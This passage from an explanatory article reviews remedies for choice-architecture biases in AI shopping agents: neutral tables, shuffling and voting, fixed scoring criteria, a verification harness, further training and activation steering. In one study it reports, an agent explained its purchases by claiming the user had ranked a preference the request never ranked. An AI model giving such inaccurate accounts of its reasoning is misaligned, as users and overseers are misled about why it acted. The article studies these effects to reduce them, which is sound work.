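The decoy, the anchor and the gain-loss wording are gone, but so is some information that the user might need. If Aria really cost $130 last week, the user may want to buy it before the price goes back up. A user who wants four pairs needs to know that only three are left. The sound engineers may be real, and their opinion may matter more than the difference in ratings. Aria Plus might fold flat or arrive two days earlier, which would have kept it in the comparison if the table had a column for either. The table also omits the number of sales behind Boreal's return rate, which could be 12 or 12,000.

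Choosing the columns is also a form of choice architecture, because it can change which options the agent sees. Without the last two columns, Aria would beat Boreal in every remaining one, and the software would delete Boreal too. A sensible precaution is to choose the columns from the user's request before opening the page, and to let the agent return to the original page for anything the table leaves out. However, each return exposes the agent to the badges again.

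A table can also bias an agent by its order, because the top row can attract the agent as the top of a web page does. In the tests by Buecheler and colleagues, structured data made Jev value a best-seller claim more highly, so reformatting a page without removing such claims could make an agent more responsive to them.

Some of these edits have better evidence behind them than others.

| Edit | What it should remove | Evidence from models |
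|---|---|---|
| State both halves of a probability | Gain-loss wording | Tested on advice questions, not on product pages |
| Delete badges | Effects of persuasive labels | Choices without labels are known; whether users end up better off is untested |
| Delete dominated products | Decoy effects | Proposed only |
| Show one total price | Errors from late charges | Proposed only |
| Shuffle the options and combine the answers | Position effects | Tested on hiring prompts and image selection |
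| Score products on the user's criteria | Most effects, if the criteria are complete | Partly tested in CAVEAT |

Deleting dominated products would remove the effect of an obvious decoy, because the model would then choose between the original two options. No one has tested how often software would delete a product that the user would have wanted.

None of these edits involves checking whether the seller's claims are true, so an invented return rate would still appear in a neutral table.

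### Shuffling and voting

An agent's software can give the same model the same products in a different order, with no memory of the previous run, and then combine the answers, for example by majority vote. A person can't repeat a choice this way, because they can see each product for the first time only once. Three products have only six possible orders. Eight products have 40,320, but eight rotations of the list are enough to put each product in each position once.

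Suppose an agent picks the better of two products 90% of the time when it comes first and 40% of the time when it comes second. With a random order, the agent is right 65% of the time. Asking once in each order and tossing a coin when the answers differ gives the same 65%. Asking ten times in each order and going with the majority requires 20 calls instead of one, but it averages out the agent's randomness while keeping the positions balanced, so the final choice is right about 95% of the time.

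Voting strengthens every remaining tendency, though, including the bad ones. If a badge leads the agent to pick the worse product 65% of the time, taking the majority of the 20 answers would raise that to about 95%. The decoy effect in the hiring study appeared even after Valkanova and Yordanov averaged over all six orders of the candidates, so shuffling doesn't remove it. If an agent always takes the first option, voting over shuffled orders produces a tie.

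A company could instead act only on answers that stay the same in every order. *When the Judge Acts* (2026) reports the effect of this rule on a Qwen model that picked the best of several images for each of 300 prompts. When it had to name only its choice, the model took the first image 44.8% of the time, compared with 27.8% by chance. Its picks beat random ones by an average of 0.047 across all prompts, and by 0.123 on the 46% of prompts where it made the same choice in every order. Those prompts contributed 0.057 (0.46 × 0.123) to the average, slightly more than the overall gain, so the model did no better than random on the rest.

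The rule is therefore good at identifying which choices to trust, but it doesn't improve the others. An agent that applied it would have to hand more than half of its decisions back to the user or settle them another way. That share might be even higher for agents choosing between closely matched headphones.

### Fixing the criteria before shopping

Another way to protect a choice is to decide how to judge the products before seeing them. Suppose the user values an hour of battery life at $2 and a tenth of a star at $1. The agent could then score each pair of headphones as

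score = 2 × hours + 10 × stars − total price

Boreal scores 68 + 43 − 93 = 18, Aria scores 60 + 46 − 90 = 16 and Aria Plus scores 56 + 45 − 97 = 4. Adding or removing Aria Plus can't change the other two scores, so an agent that always buys the highest-scoring product satisfies regularity and can't show a decoy effect. Badges, old prices and positions aren't in the formula.

The result depends heavily on the weights. If an hour of battery life is worth only $1 to the user, Aria wins, −14 to −16. Most users never state such weights, so the model would have to ask or guess. If it guesses after reading the page, the page can influence the guess.

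The order in which a request mentions preferences can also distort the weights an agent gives them. Li and colleagues asked GPT-5.6-Sol to buy products based on two preferences, such as low weight and long battery life, and changed only their order in the request. Of the products it had inspected, the agent bought the one that was best on the first-mentioned preference in 45 of 50 trips with one order and 41 of 50 with the other. In its explanations, the agent claimed that the user wanted to prioritise that preference, although the request did not rank the two.

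Li and colleagues built CAVEAT-Harness, a set of additions to the software that runs the agent. Before browsing, the model turns the request into a fixed list of requirements, preferences and any priorities the user stated. Before buying, it can call a verification tool that requires it to give evidence from the site that it has searched enough and that no missing or conflicting fact could change the comparison. This resembles the checklists pilots use. The harness does not change the shop's pages or have access to the right answers.

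The researchers compared it with the ordinary software and with a prompt that gave the agent the same advice in words. The shop used all eight of CAVEAT's steering techniques.

| Setting and model | Ordinary software | Advice in the prompt | CAVEAT-Harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| General shop, GPT-5.6-Terra at low effort | 11.7% | 30.0% | 66.7% |
| Shop with 2,112 products per task, GPT-5.6-Sol at high effort | 0.0% | 13.3% | 80.0% |

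The figures are the share of trips in which the agent bought the right product. In the general shop, the harness made each trip take 2.6 times as long and the advice 2.2 times as long, so extra time can't explain most of the harness's advantage. The same principles worked much better as required steps and tools than as recommendations.

In the larger shop, the results spread over 88 pages. With the ordinary software, all 50 of the agent's failed trips ended on the first page, even though the model was reasoning at high effort. The list of criteria alone raised the success rate to only 6.7%, while the verification tool alone raised it to 66.7%. Fixed criteria may still help an agent that sees the best product, but an agent that never reaches that product can't choose it, however well it remembers the request. A fairer test of the criteria would show the agent all the candidates at once.

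The evidence has limits. The 80.0% comes from only 15 trips, and in a small test on short-term lodging, the harness raised Terra's success rate from 2 of 12 trips to 6 of 12. Every task also had exactly one right answer, so the verification tool had something definite to check. If asked to "buy a good pair of headphones", the agent could keep checking without ever establishing that it had found the best pair.

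### Training people and changing models

Early attempts to train people out of their biases mostly disappointed, but Carey Morewedge and colleagues reported better results in *Debiasing Decisions* (2015). They had people play a computer game or watch a video about several biases, including anchoring. Playing a game once reduced the biases by at least 32% immediately and by at least 24% two months later. The videos reduced them by at least 19% both times. The games gave people practice and personal feedback, which may be why they worked better.

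The closest equivalent for a model is further training. Li and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-27B, a fairly small open model, to follow the steps in their harness. Qwen first learned from examples that GPT-5.6-Sol produced in a separate artificial environment. In the second stage, which resembles practice with feedback, Qwen shopped for laptops by itself, and GPT-5.6-Sol supplied the right action for each situation Qwen reached, including those it reached by mistake.

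On 16 tasks that did not involve laptops, the original model bought the right product in none of 48 trips with the ordinary software and in 2 with the harness. The trained model did so in 11 (22.9%). Training clearly helped, but GPT-5.6-Terra did far better with the same harness and no special training. A company that can afford a stronger model would probably gain more from using it than from training a weaker one.

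Developers can also intervene while a model is running. As a model reads, it represents the text so far as a long list of numbers, called a *hidden state*. *Activation steering* adds something to this list, or subtracts something from it, in order to change the model's behaviour. In *CogBias*, the researchers compared hidden states under prompts that encouraged a bias with hidden states under prompts that discouraged it. The average difference gave a direction v, which they then subtracted from the hidden state h:

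h′ = h − αv

A larger α means stronger steering. At the best settings, steering reduced the share of biased answers by 26% to 32% in Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B. Across 25 tests of general ability, Llama lost less than one percentage point on average, while Qwen lost 19.0 points when steered against judgment biases such as anchoring and 10.8 points when steered against biases in processing information, such as order effects. Such losses would outweigh the benefit of resisting anchors if they left an agent unable to compare products properly.

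Random directions also reduced bias, and the directions learned from the prompts did only 1.6% better. Much of the improvement may therefore come from disturbing the model in general rather than from removing a particular bias.

Hwang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Framing Matters*, combine steering with a prompt. Their method, VALIGN, begins by asking the model which values it bases decisions on, and extracts a direction w from its hidden state. It then measures how the hidden state moves when a scenario becomes more vivid or emphasises the short or long term, and summarises those movements as four directions, v₁ to v₄. During a decision, VALIGN tells the model to rely on its core values, adds w and removes whatever part of the result lies along the four directions:

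h* = h + αw

h′ = h* − Σᵢ (h* · vᵢ) vᵢ

The researchers tested it on moral, medical, legal and personal dilemmas with two options each. The table shows how often a change in framing reversed the model's decision.

| Model | No remedy | Instruction to be objective | VALIGN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 28.6% | 50.7% | 13.2% |
| Mistral-7B | 21.9% | 52.3% | 18.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 32.3% | 53.1% | 21.1% |

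Hwang and colleagues conclude that prompts amplify framing effects. But the instruction may just have made these small models erratic, since a model that chose at random between two options would also reverse itself half the time. Their step-by-step reasoning prompt and an existing steering method also increased reversals.

VALIGN substantially reduces reversals for Llama and Qwen, but reversals alone are an incomplete measure of success, because a model that ignored the scenario and always gave the same answer would never reverse itself. Some of the framings also seem to change the content as well as the presentation. In one example, a post with "harmful ideology" becomes a contested idea that raises an open debate, and a reader could reasonably treat those two posts differently. None of the framings involved prices or return rates.

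Steering also requires access to the model's hidden states. A company that runs an open model on its own computers has this access, but one that uses Claude or GPT through an ordinary API does not. The company using the API can still change the instructions, the tools and the page.

### What carries over from people

Telling a model to be fair or careful is about as unreliable as telling a person, and Wilson and Brekke's account fits both cases. A model prompted to correct for a decoy still has to detect the decoy's influence and judge its size. Methods that specify an action transfer better from people to models. The verification tool gives the agent a specific step to take before it buys, much as considering the opposite gives a person a specific thing to think about. Answering several bets together made it easier for GPT-4o to avoid inconsistent answers. Training also transfers, although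 a model needs many examples, while an afternoon of training may be enough for a person.

The most effective remedies for wording and position effects use one model to extract the facts from the page and another, which never sees the page, to make the choice. A shopper can't do the same, because someone who has read "was $130" can't unread it. Orchestras used a similar arrangement when they put musicians behind a screen at auditions, which worked because the jury needed only the sound. But a shopping agent often needs some of the information the filter would remove, and it may not know which part until it has read the request closely or asked the user a question.

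Editing the agent's input suits some effects much better than others. Gain-loss wording is the best candidate, because converting it correctly preserves the probability information. A dominated product is usually safe to remove if the comparison covers everything the user cares about. Badges and endorsements are harder, since some of them are informative. Crossed-out prices are the hardest, because deleting them also deletes honest discounts and restating them barely helps. The agent has to find out whether anyone ever paid the crossed-out price.
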